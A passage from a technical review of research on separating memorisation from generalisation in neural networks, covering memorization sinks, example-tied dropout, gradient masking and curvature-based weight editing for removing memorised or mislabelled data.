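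The last step uses an earlier result about two-layer linear networks. If training starts from certain initial weights and takes infinitely small steps, it ends at the smallest weights that fit the data. Since $W_{\text{dis}}$ isn't the smallest solution, training doesn't end there.

The proof defines the entangled solution as one that fits every example, but doesn't construct one or show that it exists. This is a serious gap for a linear network, because changing how the network uses a general feature also changes its output on other examples with that feature, which it must still fit exactly. The same preference for small weights had the opposite result in the toy model of Sagawa and colleagues, where the classifier memorised each minority example through that example's private noise. Ghosal and colleagues take their theorem as a sign that entanglement is inherent to current training methods,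 but the experiment with the stories is better evidence for that.

### Wrong answers built on right ones

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Reason to Rote*, which examines how a network produces a memorised answer. They trained small transformers on two artificial tasks, with wrong answers for 5% of the training examples.

One task was to add two four-digit numbers. Of the 40,000 training sums, 2,000 had answers that were wrong in every digit. The other task was to answer questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" The model had been given separately the facts that Drew is Adam's mentor and that Drew has a crush on Helen, so it could combine them to get the answer. Of the 6,400 training questions, 320 had wrong answers.

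The models learned to reason before they memorised. On the addition task, the model at first gave the right answers to the mislabelled sums, although it had never seen those answers. Its accuracy on them reached nearly 100% by step 4,000 of training, and it started switching to the wrong answers in its training data only after step 5,000.

Even after memorising the wrong answers, the model still computed the right ones internally. Du and colleagues applied the model's output layer to its intermediate layers, which shows what the model would answer if it stopped there. One layer before the end, it would have given the correct first digit for about 50% of the mislabelled sums and the memorised one for about 10%. At the last layer, those figures were about 0% and 100%. A 500-million-parameter model trained from scratch on the same sums also computed the right answer first and overwrote it later.

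In the two-step questions, a model could memorise "Adam, mentor, crush" and a wrong name without working out who the mentor is. Du and colleagues tested this by erasing information about the middle person from the model's internal state. They trained linear classifiers to identify that person, removed the directions that the classifiers used, and repeated this until the classifiers' accuracy fell below 10%. The erasure hurt the memorised wrong answers substantially, though less than it hurt correct answers to new questions. The memorised answers therefore depended partly on a reasoning step that memorisation did not require.

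To find the neurons involved in addition, they used activation patching. They replaced a neuron's activation with the one from a copy of the same model saved at step 1,000, before it had memorised anything, and checked how the output changed. One of the mislabelled sums was 3536 + 4028, which the training data gave as 6108 instead of 7564. The most influential neuron for this memorised answer responds strongly to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. On this sum, its activation was 2.07 in the early copy and 0.18 in the final model. Its responses to other sums became noisier but kept the same broad pattern.

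This is a problem for any method that searches for memories by ablation. The neuron contributes to the memorised answer by staying almost inactive, so setting it to zero would hardly affect that answer but would disturb the many ordinary sums to which the neuron responds.

But the memory could be separated from the general skill to some extent. When Du and colleagues restored the early activations for a whole layer of neurons at a time, the higher layers lost most of their support for the memorised answers, while performance on new sums barely suffered. This method needs a copy of the network from before it memorised, and it works because this model generalised first. Du and colleagues point out that networks sometimes memorise first. They also call memorising wrong labels benign, because the model still solved new sums, and contrast it with learning a spurious feature, which hurts performance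 on new data.

Some evidence suggests the same reliance in models trained on ordinary text. *Position* (2026) describes experiments that altered a model's internal states to make it produce memorised tokens. More than half of the successful alterations used only components for general language modelling. If that is typical, it would explain why deleting memorised text often makes the whole model worse.

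### Giving each example its own neurons

If ordinary training mixes the two, one remedy is to decide in advance where the memories will go. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* does this with a method called example-tied dropout. (Ordinary dropout switches off random neurons during training so that a network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them.) It works as follows:

1. In each layer, choose a fixed fraction of the neurons, $p_{\text{gen}}$, to stay on for every example. These are the generalising neurons.
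2. From the rest, assign a small fixed set to each training example, with a size controlled by $p_{\text{mem}}$. These are its memorising neurons.
3. Whenever the example comes up in training, run the network with the generalising neurons and that example's own memorising neurons, and switch off all the others.
4. After training, switch off all the memorising neurons for good.

Every example updates the generalising neurons, so anything useful to many examples can build up in them. An example's memorising neurons are active much less often, so other examples are less likely to overwrite what is stored in them.

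The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10 and on two sets of digit images, MNIST (handwritten) and SVHN (photographed house numbers), with 10% of the labels in each set wrong. The table gives accuracy with the memorising neurons on and off. For mislabelled images, "accuracy" means how often the model gives the wrong label from the training data.

| Dataset | Memorising neurons | Correctly labelled, training | Mislabelled, training | Test |
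|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | On | 99.9% | 99.3% | 79.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Off | 90.8% | 3.1% | 82.7% |
| MNIST | On | 100% | 100% | 99.0% |
| MNIST | Off | 99.2% | 0.1% | 99.3% |
| SVHN | On | 99.9% | 99.6% | 89.5% |
| SVHN | Off | 95.8% | 1.4% | 89.6% |

Turning off the memorising neurons removes nearly all memory of the wrong labels. The CIFAR-10 network then misclassifies 17.3% of test images. If its errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would give any particular wrong label about 2% of the time by chance. The observed rate is 3.1%, which leaves only about one percentage point for memory to explain.

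The nine-point loss on correctly labelled training images is harder to judge. Most of the lost images the researchers examined were ambiguous, unusual or mislabelled in the original dataset, which suggests that the network had memorised them too. Accuracy on correctly labelled training images is still eight points higher than on test images, so the generalising neurons have probably memorised some of the training images.

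With a comparable fraction of the network active, ordinary dropout and a sparse network still fitted at least 99.5% of the mislabelled images. So tying examples to particular neurons seems to matter, not just having fewer active neurons. The method also tolerated a wide range of settings, though generalising neurons memorised more as their share of the network grew. When the researchers raised that share from 10% to 60%, with the larger of two values of $p_{\text{mem}}$, accuracy after removal rose from 86.9% to 95.0% on correctly labelled training images and from 2.8% to 6.9% on mislabelled ones.

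### FairDropout on minority groups

Nanfack and Belilovsky applied the same method to minority groups and called it FairDropout. "Fair" means that every example gets the same number of memorising neurons. The method needs no group labels because it treats a blond man and a blond woman alike, and training determines which examples use their memorising neurons.

In their first test, they added a FairDropout layer to a ResNet-50, designated 20% of that layer's neurons as generalising neurons, and trained the network on CelebA. With the memorising neurons on, worst-group accuracy on new photographs was about 45%, much the same as after ordinary training. Turning those neurons off raised it to about 80%.

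They then ran a benchmark on five datasets, choosing settings without group labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy over three runs, along with the best result from the other methods that they compared:

| Dataset | Task | Ordinary training | FairDropout | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond or other hair | 69.1% | 75.6% | 74.1% |
| MetaShift | Cats or dogs | 82.1% | 85.9% | 85.1% |
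| Waterbirds | Waterbirds or landbirds | 57.6% | 77.8% | 89.0% |
| MultiNLI | How two sentences relate | 66.4% | 70.3% | 66.8% |
| MIMIC-CXR | Chest X-rays with or without findings | 68.6% | 70.6% | 68.7% |

FairDropout beats ordinary training on every dataset, but on CelebA the 35-point gain has shrunk to 6.5. Ordinary training does far better here than the 45% in the first test, which shows how much its worst-group accuracy depends on the choice of settings. Its results also vary a lot between runs on CelebA, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points. (Two of the rival methods, Mixup and LISA, have identical figures for all five datasets, so one of those rows is probably a copying error.)

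The best of the other methods on Waterbirds, DFR, retrains only the last layer of an ordinary network on balanced data. It reaches 89.0% worst-group accuracy without removing any memorising neurons, so raising it on this dataset doesn't seem to require their removal. Combining DFR with FairDropout gave 89.9%.

The share of generalising neurons also has a large effect. With a small $p_{\text{mem}}$ on CelebA, FairDropout reached 71.7% when 20% of the neurons were generalising but only 56.1% when 50% were, which is well below the benchmark figure for ordinary training. The generalising neurons may start to memorise when there are enough of them. A simpler explanation is that a narrow layer could make it harder for the network to fit exceptions. Comparing against an equally narrow layer with no memorising neurons would help distinguish the two explanations, but the benchmark doesn't include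 this comparison.

### Why routing the updates was not enough

A stricter approach would be to stop memorised examples from changing the generalising neurons. Ghosal and colleagues tried this on the repeated stories, following an earlier method called gradient routing. They divided the neurons in each feed-forward layer into two groups. Repeated stories could update only the memorising group, and stories seen once could update only the generalising group.

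It failed in two ways. Even with all its neurons on, the model predicted new stories worse than an ordinarily trained model did, presumably because the generalising neurons could not learn anything from the repeated stories. Removing the memorising neurons made its predictions even worse, and this damage grew as training went on.

The second failure is surprising because only the repeated stories had ever updated the neurons that were removed. It occurred because routing restricted the updates but left both groups of neurons active on every story. Suppose the right output for a new story is 10 and the memorising neurons contribute 1. The generalising neurons then learn to supply 9, so removing the memorising neurons reduces the output to 9. Ghosal and colleagues call this co-adaptation.

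They proved a version of it for a simple two-layer linear network in which only the second layer learns. Let $f_d$ be the network after removal, and $\tilde f$ a network that never saw the memorised example. Then

$$\lVert f_d(x) - \tilde f(x)\rVert \;\ge\; N\gamma(1-\gamma)^N c^2\,\lVert x\rVert$$

where $N$ is the number of training steps since the memorising neurons last changed, $\gamma$ is the step size, and $c$ is the smallest similarity between any two inputs, which has to be positive. The bound at first grows with $N$, as the damage did in the experiment. But it peaks at about $1/\gamma$ steps and then shrinks, so the theorem doesn't establish that co-adaptation keeps getting worse.

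### Memorization sinks

The design that Ghosal and colleagues recommend adapts the idea behind example-tied dropout to text. In their main small experiment, 70% of the neurons in each feed-forward layer are shared and always on. The other 30% form a pool of memorization sinks. Each sequence has an identifier that determines which 30% of the pool is on, so the same sinks come on whenever that sequence is repeated. After training, all the sinks are switched off.

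Every sequence updates the shared neurons, so they can learn general features from the repeated stories too. They are also paired with a different combination of sinks for each new story, which makes it hard for them to depend on any particular sink. This deals with both failures of gradient routing.

The shared neurons don't also memorise the stories because memories interfere with one another. A model learns a repeated story a little better each time it sees it, then partly forgets it while training on other text. Ghosal and colleagues show in a simplified model that forgetting increases with the number of updates on other sequences and with those sequences' similarity to the memorised one. Shared neurons receive all of those updates, while a sink that is on for 30% of sequences receives only 30% of them, so the sink retains the story for longer. Once the sinks can predict the story, little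 error remains to train the shared neurons to predict it too.

Their experiments support this account. When a single story appeared every 40 training steps, an ordinary model kept forgetting and relearning it, with larger swings than a model with sinks. Isolation got worse when 70% of the sinks were on for each sequence, as expected if interference is what matters. It also got worse when half of the repeats had the wrong identifier, although wrong identifiers on 10% did little harm.

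In the experiment with 100 repeated stories, a model with its sinks turned off predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model. Its loss on the repeated stories rose from nearly zero to about 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorised them. This was a better trade-off than either post-hoc method achieved, but the shared neurons still predicted the repeated stories considerably better than the model that had not memorised them.

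Ghosal and colleagues then trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, on 1 billion and 2 billion tokens. Most of the data was general text, with 5,000 TinyStories documents as a small domain that the model would benefit from seeing repeatedly. After ordinary training, the loss on repeated stories was about 200 times lower than on new ones. Switching off the sinks closed at least half of that gap. The models still predicted new stories about as well as ordinary models trained on the same repeats, and at least as well as models that saw each story only once.

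At this scale, the method removes much of the memorisation with little loss of general ability. However, up to half of the gap remains, so the model is still far from matching one trained on each story at most once.

### Removing one source at a time

Switching off every sink removes all the memories at once. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, extended the method to remove a single source. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia, treating each of the roughly 6 million articles as a separate source. Each layer had 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 sinks, from which a random-number generator seeded with an article's title chose 100 for that article.

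With so many articles, each sink neuron is shared by about 75,000 of them. An article is therefore identified by its combination of 100 neurons rather than by a neuron of its own.

To test removal, they asked the model to fill in blanks in factual sentences. They counted a fact as known if the model thought the right answer more likely than the average of several plausible wrong ones. "Removing" an article meant running the model with the sinks of the most similar other article. They then compared the result with a model retrained without the article, which is close to the comparison in Feldman's definition of memorisation. The facts fell into three types:

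- Unique facts appear only in the removed article, and the retrained model doesn't know them. The original model lost these when its sinks were switched.
- Inferred facts also appear only there, but the retrained model can still work them out. The original model kept these.
- Shared facts appear in several articles, and the model kept these too.

A clean removal should reduce a model's knowledge of the target article much more than its knowledge of related articles. Two post-hoc methods trained an ordinary model further to make that article less likely, and both reduced its knowledge of related articles about as fast as its knowledge of the target.

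The model with sinks also averaged 56.0% on four general benchmarks, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary model of the same size. On one of these, Winogrande, both scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing, so the tests might miss a modest loss of ability.

In another experiment, Ghosal and colleagues added the seven Harry Potter books to web text and gave the books their own set of sinks. With those sinks off, the model's loss on the books matched that of a model trained without them. When trained on some of the text, it also relearned the books about as fast as that model did. By contrast, an ordinary model whose knowledge of the books had been removed after training recovered it within ten training steps. This suggests that, with the sinks off, the knowledge was absent from the rest of the network and not just harder to reach.

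These tests switch sinks rather than deleting them. Permanently zeroing an article's 100 sinks would also remove at least one sink from roughly 70% of other articles. Losing one or two sinks out of 100 may do little harm, but the losses would add up over many deletions. The method also requires defining the sources before training, and Ghosal and colleagues note that they have no solution for requests that don't match a source.

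### A better form of routing

Later work suggests that the failure of gradient routing was specific to one version of the method. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) isolated a whole topic using a form called selective gradient masking. Text labelled as belonging to the topic updates only a reserved part of the network. For some of the other text, they switch the reserved part off while the model makes its predictions, so the rest of the network learns to work without it, which directly counters co-adaptation. The remaining text is unlabelled and updates the whole network, which lets it keep learning general features.

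One study trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and reserved 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each feed-forward layer, plus one of 32 attention heads, for biology. Removing the reserved part gave a better trade-off between losing biology and keeping other knowledge than excluding biology articles from the training data. The method needed about 5 to 6% more computing to reach the same general performance. Relearning biology took 350 steps, compared with 50 when a standard method had removed it after training.

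The method also worked when some of the text on the topic was unlabelled. In smaller models trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the language to remove, up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled. In the largest of these, with 64 million parameters, the rest of the network learned only as much Spanish from the unlabelled text as an ordinary model would learn from 0.5 to 2% of it. Less Spanish leaked into the rest of the network in larger models, though all of these models are tiny by current standards. Once the reserved part had started to specialise, unlabelled Spanish text mostly updated that part, even without masking.

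*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies selective gradient masking to a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many small subnetworks called experts. The model's original experts already hold hazardous knowledge, and further training writes that knowledge into new experts that can be removed. Meanwhile, the original experts train on general text with the new ones switched off, which is intended to make their own hazardous knowledge decay. This approach falls between building separation in from the start and deleting neurons afterwards. If it works well, networks that weren't designed for removal could be given a removable part later, though they would need more training.

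### From separable networks to ordinary ones

All of these methods change where a network stores memories. Their success shows that good generalising features and removable memories can exist in the same network, at least for wrong labels, repeated stories and single articles. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces such a network. An ordinary ResNet-9 and one trained with example-tied dropout can fit the same wrong labels but store them quite differently.

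It also does not follow that the two cannot be separated in ordinary networks. The evidence for that is mainly failed searches, which may have failed because the search methods were poor or because there was nothing to find. Networks with sinks could be used to test the methods, since their designers know which neurons hold the memories. If integrated gradients found the sinks in such a network and still failed in an ordinary one, the failure would be much stronger evidence of entanglement. Ghosal and colleagues ran their post-hoc searches only on ordinary models.

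## The view that the two separate by direction and not by neuron

Searches for removable neurons in ordinary networks may also have failed because neurons are the wrong unit to remove. A network could keep memorised examples and generalising features separate even if every neuron held some of both. Removing the memorised examples would then mean deleting directions, which are weighted combinations of many neurons or weights, like the private noise vectors in the toy model of Sagawa and colleagues. Unlike memorization sinks, this would require no change to training.

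The clearest evidence comes from small networks that learn arithmetic, because researchers know exactly what the generalising feature looks like there.

### Addition with wrong answers

In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks to add two whole numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained on half of the 12,769 possible sums. In the hardest case, they gave 80% of the training sums random wrong answers, so about 5,100 were wrong and 1,300 were right. They then tested the networks on new sums with correct answers.

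Each neuron has three lists of 113 weights: $u$ for the first number $a$, $v$ for the second number $b$, and $w$ for the possible answers $c$. In a network that has learned the rule, each list is a wave that repeats $\omega$ times over the 113 positions:

$$u_a = \cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi\omega a}{113} + \varphi_1\right),\quad v_b = \cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi\omega b}{113} + \varphi_2\right),\quad w_c = \cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi\omega c}{113} + \varphi_3\right)$$

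The phases $\varphi$ say where each wave starts, and they have to satisfy $\varphi_1 + \varphi_2 = \varphi_3$. If the neuron adds $u_a$ and $v_b$, squares the result and multiplies it by $w_c$, its contribution to the score of answer $c$ includes the term

$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi\omega(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

The other terms depend on the phases and roughly cancel out over many neurons. This term is largest when $c$ is the right answer. A single frequency isn't enough to separate the right answer clearly from the others, because with $\omega = 1$ the answers next to it score 99.8% as high. But if the network uses all 56 possible frequencies equally, the terms add up to 56 for the right answer and −0.5 for every other answer.

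Liu and Lu's main networks use ReLU instead of squaring. ReLU replaces negative inputs with zero. Nobody has an exact formula for that case, but the trained weights had nearly the same form as with squaring.

### Keeping one frequency per neuron

Liu and Lu used this to split each neuron in two. They applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a list of numbers into waves, to find the strongest frequency in the neuron's output weights $w$. They kept that frequency in all three lists and put everything else into a second, residual network.

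When 80% of the labels were wrong, the unfiltered network did badly on new sums, but the filtered one was almost perfect. The residual network could still reproduce most of the wrong answers but did poorly on new sums. So the network had learned the rule from 1,300 correct examples, but the memorised answers interfered with its use on new sums.

The rule appears to come from training and not from the filter, even though Liu and Lu designed the filter knowing the answer. The filter leaves the phases as training set them, and waves with random phases would not produce correct sums. In the trained networks, the phases of the filtered waves approximately satisfied the condition above. Liu and Lu also replaced the ReLU with squaring, or with a reversed ReLU, after training. Accuracy on new sums stayed the same or improved, while accuracy on the wrong labels fell. This suggests that the rule is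 in the weights in a fairly robust form and that the memories of the wrong labels depend on finer details.

The separation is less clean in a transformer trained on the same task. Keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in its output layer raised accuracy on new sums from 76.8% to 87.8%, but the network still gave 36.8% of the memorised wrong answers.

These networks also memorised first and generalised much later. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) introduced this kind of test bed and named the delay. Because of this order of learning, Du and colleagues' method of restoring activations from an early copy of the model wouldn't work here.

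### Two sets of neurons that don't overlap

Liu and Lu then tried to get the same result by choosing whole neurons. They ranked the neurons by one of two scores. The first measures how strongly a neuron's output weights concentrate on a few frequencies. The second, which they call neuron strength, is the largest contribution a neuron could make to the output, and it requires no knowledge of the task. They took the top-ranked neurons, choosing the number that gave the best accuracy on a separate set of correctly answered sums. They also took the smallest group from the bottom of the ranking that could still reproduce the wrong labels to a chosen accuracy.

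In wide enough networks, the two sets had no neurons in common, which looks like the separation that the neuron view predicts. But keeping only the top set improved accuracy on new sums much less than the frequency filter did, even though Liu and Lu had used correct answers to choose that set.

An invented example with six neurons shows how both results can be true. Consider one mislabelled sum and the points that each neuron adds to the right answer and to the memorised wrong one:

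| Neurons | Right answer, each | Wrong answer, each | Total, right against wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 3 | 2 | 9 against 6 |
| 4 to 6 | 1 | 4 | 3 against 12 |
| All six | | | 12 against 18 |

The full network gives the wrong answer. Neurons 1 to 3 alone give the right one, and neurons 4 to 6 alone give the wrong one, so each set can produce its answer without the other. But neurons 1 to 3 hold a third of the memorised part, and deleting neurons 4 to 6 removes a quarter of the rule. Removing the memorised part from all six neurons instead would leave 12 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one.

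Liu and Lu's selection procedure only requires each set to be sufficient for its own task, so the top set could still encode the wrong labels, and the bottom set the rule. When they applied the frequency filter to the top set alone, it did considerably worse than on the whole network. The neurons they left out must therefore have held useful parts of the rule.

### Why an earlier study could prune neurons

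Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, had reported nearly the opposite. They trained a similar network with 35% of the labels randomised, and it fitted the wrong labels while classifying new sums almost perfectly. They scored each neuron $k$ by its inverse participation ratio:

$$\mathrm{IPR}_k = \left(\frac{\lVert \tilde w_k \rVert_4}{\lVert \tilde w_k \rVert_2}\right)^4$$

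Here $\tilde w_k$ is the Fourier transform of a list of weights, and the final score is the average over the neuron's three lists. The score is lowest when a list spreads evenly over all frequencies and rises as the list concentrates on a few. The neurons fell into a high-scoring cluster and a low-scoring one.

When Doshi and colleagues pruned neurons starting with the lowest scores, accuracy on the wrong labels fell steadily while accuracy on new sums stayed high, so the removal was clean as measured by accuracy. When they started with the highest scores, accuracy on new sums fell and the network kept its wrong answers.

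The scoring method doesn't explain the disagreement, because Liu and Lu used a version of the same score. The set-ups differ in several other ways:

| | Doshi and colleagues | Liu and Lu |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers added modulo | 97 | 113 |
| Activation | Squaring | Mainly ReLU |
| Hidden neurons | 500 in the main experiments | 17 to 4,097 |
| Wrong labels | 35% in the pruning experiment | Up to 80% |
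| Training loss | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
| Training steps | 2,000 | 200,000 |

The most important difference is probably the network's accuracy before pruning. Doshi and colleagues started near 100% on new sums, so the remaining neurons only had to keep the correct answer ranked first. Pruning could remove part of the rule without changing any answers, as in the six-neuron example. Liu and Lu started with networks whose memorised examples were causing errors on new sums, which makes a partial separation easy to tell from a full one.

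Doshi and colleagues also found some evidence of mixing. In networks trained without weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the low-scoring neurons both memorised wrong labels and cancelled some of the leftover terms in the rule. Removing them therefore affected the loss on new sums in two opposing ways, which were not visible in the accuracy. So neurons can sometimes be separated well enough for practical purposes, at least in a small network with moderate noise that has already learned its task.

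Both methods of finding the rule also depend on knowing its form. Periodic weights mean little in a network that classifies birds. Even for multiplication modulo 113, selecting neurons by periodicity gave no noticeable improvement, whereas selecting them by neuron strength did help.

### Sharp for one example, flat on average

A more general method is to identify directions by the curvature of the loss, which measures how quickly the loss gets worse as the weights move in a given direction. Earlier studies had found that the loss on a single memorised example is sharply curved, because small changes to the weights can destroy the memory. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, argue that when the loss is averaged over many examples, the directions used for memorisation have low curvature.

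The average in question is the Fisher information:

$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i$$

Each matrix $F_i$ measures how much small changes to the weights alter the network's predictions on example $i$. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 examples that all rely on a shared direction, with a curvature of 1 for each example and therefore an average of 1. Suppose the network also memorises one example through a separate direction, with a curvature of 20 for that example and zero for the others. The average curvature in this second direction is only 0.02, one-fiftieth of the shared direction's average, even though its curvature for the memorised example is 20 times as high.

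This also explains how neurons can be critical for a minority group and still barely affect the average loss. Merullo and colleagues look for low sensitivity overall, whereas You and colleagues looked for high sensitivity within the group.

They edit a weight matrix $W$ as follows:

1. Run a sample of ordinary data through the model, about 20 million tokens in the case of a language model. Record the activations $a$ that enter the matrix and the gradients $g$ on its output side.
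2. Compute the averages $A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$ and $G = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$. Find their eigenvectors, which are the perpendicular directions along which the activations and gradients vary, and the eigenvalues, which measure how large they are in each direction.
3. Rewrite $W$ as a sum of components $C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^\top$, one for each pair of a gradient direction $u_i$ and an activation direction $v_j$. The approximate curvature of a component is $\lambda_i\mu_j$, the product of the two eigenvalues.
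4. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen fraction of the total. Set the others to zero and rebuild the matrix.

The method needs no list of memorised examples, although Merullo and colleagues did use such examples to choose which layers to edit.

They tested it on a vision transformer trained on ImageNet with 10% random labels. Before the edit, the network gave the memorised wrong label for 81.6% of the mislabelled training images and the true label for 10.5%. Afterwards those figures were 3.5% and 66.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%, almost halfway to the 77.2% of a network trained without wrong labels. Editing by direction can therefore remove memorised wrong labels fairly cleanly, even in a network of realistic size.

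### What a language model lost and kept

The main experiments used the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, an open language model. Merullo and colleagues collected passages that the model could recite from its training data, along with well-known historical quotations. They edited three of the model's 32 layers, keeping 60% of the curvature, and compared the result with two other methods. One uses examples of the text to be forgotten to learn a mask that switches off individual weights. The other also removes directions, but it chooses those with the smallest singular values in the weight matrices, which can be computed without data.

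| Edit | Training passages recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Mask on individual weights | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| Curvature | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Singular values | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

(Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.)

Both methods based on directions removed many more of the quotations than the mask did. This favours directions over individual weights, but the comparison isn't entirely fair, since the mask had been trained to forget a different kind of passage. Plain singular values did about as well as curvature on this model, but worse on a 1-billion-parameter version and on the vision transformer.

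The abilities that the curvature edit damaged are more relevant to minority examples. The model kept 95 to 106% of its original performance on tests of logical reasoning, and 93 to 99% on questions that came with a text containing the answer. It kept 74 to 86% on questions that it had to answer from memory, and only 66 to 74% on arithmetic. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original model but added 20, 80 and 160 incorrectly, getting 220 instead of 260.

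The edit reduced accuracy most on rare facts. Accuracy on some common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed, but on the rarest kind, a company's chief executive, it fell by 78% relative to the original model. Merullo and colleagues took the order of frequency from a different model's training data, so it is approximate. A model can use the name of a chief executive in many sentences it has never seen, which makes this knowledge different from a recited passage, yet the edit still removed most of it.

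The mask on individual weights did less damage on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where accuracy fell from 67.5% to 61.0% with the mask and to 44.7% with the curvature edit. So the curvature method removes more memorised text, including text that nobody has identified beforehand, but it also removes more of the model's rarely used knowledge.

Editing individual weights may also work better than this mask suggests. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) removed memorisation from Pythia, another family of open language models, by intervening on a small set of highly influential parameters. They studied rare training sequences as well as repeated ones, so their result is a counterexample to any strong claim that only directions can separate memorisation from generalisation.

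### Noise images and wrong labels

In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) examined when the curvature method works. They trained ResNet-20, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 until it fitted every training image. They then computed each layer's Fisher information exactly, whereas Merullo and colleagues had approximated it. Finally, they kept only the top $k$ directions of one layer at a time.

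In one experiment they added 500 images of random noise with random labels, about 1% of the training set. A network can fit such images only by memorising them. When they kept about 45 directions in the first layer, accuracy was close to its maximum on real training and test images but below 30% on the noise images. In the last layer they found no separation. Accuracy on real and noise images rose together as they kept more directions, presumably because the network has by then turned both into the same kind of evidence for a class.

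In the other experiment, Bernstein and colleagues gave 10% of the real images wrong labels. The result now depended on which images they used to compute the Fisher information. With only the correctly labelled images, the method worked in the first layer and in a late convolutional layer, and the network recovered some of the true labels. When they included the mislabelled images, the first layer behaved much as before, but the separation weakened in the late layer and failed when they projected all layers together.

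They also measured which images contribute to which directions. In the first layer, real images dominated the top directions and noise images contributed mostly to the bottom ones, as the averaging argument predicts. But mislabelled and correctly labelled images contributed in a constant ratio across all directions. A mislabelled frog still looks like a frog, so it probably uses many of the same directions as other frogs. A gull in a forest probably shares many directions with other gulls too, which suggests that minority examples will be harder to separate than noise images.

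Even the noise images shared some directions with one another. Removing the nine most sensitive directions for one noise image lowered accuracy on the whole set of noise images from 100% to 75.6%, but lowered accuracy on real test images by only about one point. The directions used to memorise images therefore seem to overlap more with one another than with those used for generalising features.

The dependence on clean data is a problem for minority groups. Someone who knows which labels are wrong can leave those images out of the average, but leaving out the minority images would mean that any generalising feature used only for them had no curvature and was among the first removed.

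### How rare a feature can be before it is cut

The Waterbirds training set gives a sense of the numbers. What follows is an illustration and not a published result. Suppose that every image contributes equally to the curvature of each direction it uses, and nothing to the others. A direction's average curvature is then just the share of images that use it:

| Direction used by | Images | Share of the average |
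|---|---|---|
| All landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73% |
| All waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22% |
| All landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| All waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| A single memorised image | 1 | 0.02% |

A feature shared by all 56 waterbirds on land has 56 times the curvature of a single memory, so a curvature cut-off could in principle keep one and remove the other. But the feature has only 1/62 the curvature of one shared by all landbirds on land.

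Suppose there are only these four shared features and one private memory for each of the 240 minority images. The shared features add up to 100% and the memories to another 5%. Keeping 75% of the total curvature, as Merullo and colleagues did in their vision transformer, would retain only the first two features. The edit would remove every memory, but also both of the minority's generalising features. Keeping all four features and none of the memories would require a cut-off between 94.1% and 95.2%, and nothing in the curvature itself marks that range.

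A real network has many more directions, so the exact window means little. The general problem also appears in a linear model that Bernstein and colleagues solved exactly. In their model, $r$ inputs carry information about the label, $d$ inputs are pure noise with a variance of 1, and there are $n$ training examples. An informative input stands out from the noise only if its variance is greater than

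$$1 + \sqrt{\frac{d}{n-r}}$$

With $d = 100$ and $n - r = 400$, the threshold is 1.5. An input with a variance of 1.3 is informative, but its direction mixes with the noise, so a cut-off that removes the noise also removes part of the input. With $n - r = 10{,}000$, the threshold falls to 1.1 and the same input is safe from the cut-off. In this model, removing nothing is best when few labels are wrong, and removing the flattest directions helps more than it hurts only at higher rates of noise.

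The assumption of equal contributions is the weakest part of the Waterbirds illustration. In a two-class network that gives one class probability $p$, an image's contribution is proportional to $p(1-p)$. An image classified with 99% confidence contributes 0.0099, and one with 80% confidence contributes 0.16, or 16 times as much. If the network were that much less confident about waterbirds on land, their shared feature would rise from under 2% to about 26% of the curvature of the landbird feature. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) gives some support for this, as it found that the loss on rare classes, taken class by class, is much more sharply curved than the loss on common ones. However, lower confidence would also make the private memories of those images sharper by the same factor, so it wouldn't help to distinguish them from the shared feature.

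Frequency still affects curvature averaged over the whole dataset. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) showed in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* that when a linear classifier assigns most examples to the correct class, the curvature for a class's weights depends mainly on examples of that class, so it tends to grow with the class's frequency. Their result is about whole classes, but the same averaging applies to a group within a class.

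Giving each of the four groups equal weight in the average could fix this. In the illustration, every shared feature then gets 25%, and a single memorised waterbird on land gets 0.45%. Any cut-off between 50% and 67% of the total curvature would keep all four features and remove all the memories, so choosing one would be much easier. But this requires group labels, and a generalising feature of an unlabelled rare group would still be near the bottom with the memories.

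## The view that fitting rare examples is part of generalising

A curvature cut-off is likely to remove a rare group's generalising features along with its memorised examples. In 2019 Feldman gave a reason to expect a similar problem with any method. When a training set contains only one example of something, nobody can tell from the data whether memorising it will help with new examples. To be as accurate as possible, a network therefore has to memorise nearly all such examples. If this is right, memorising rare examples is part of generalising, and removing what the network memorised will often make it worse at new examples of the same kind.

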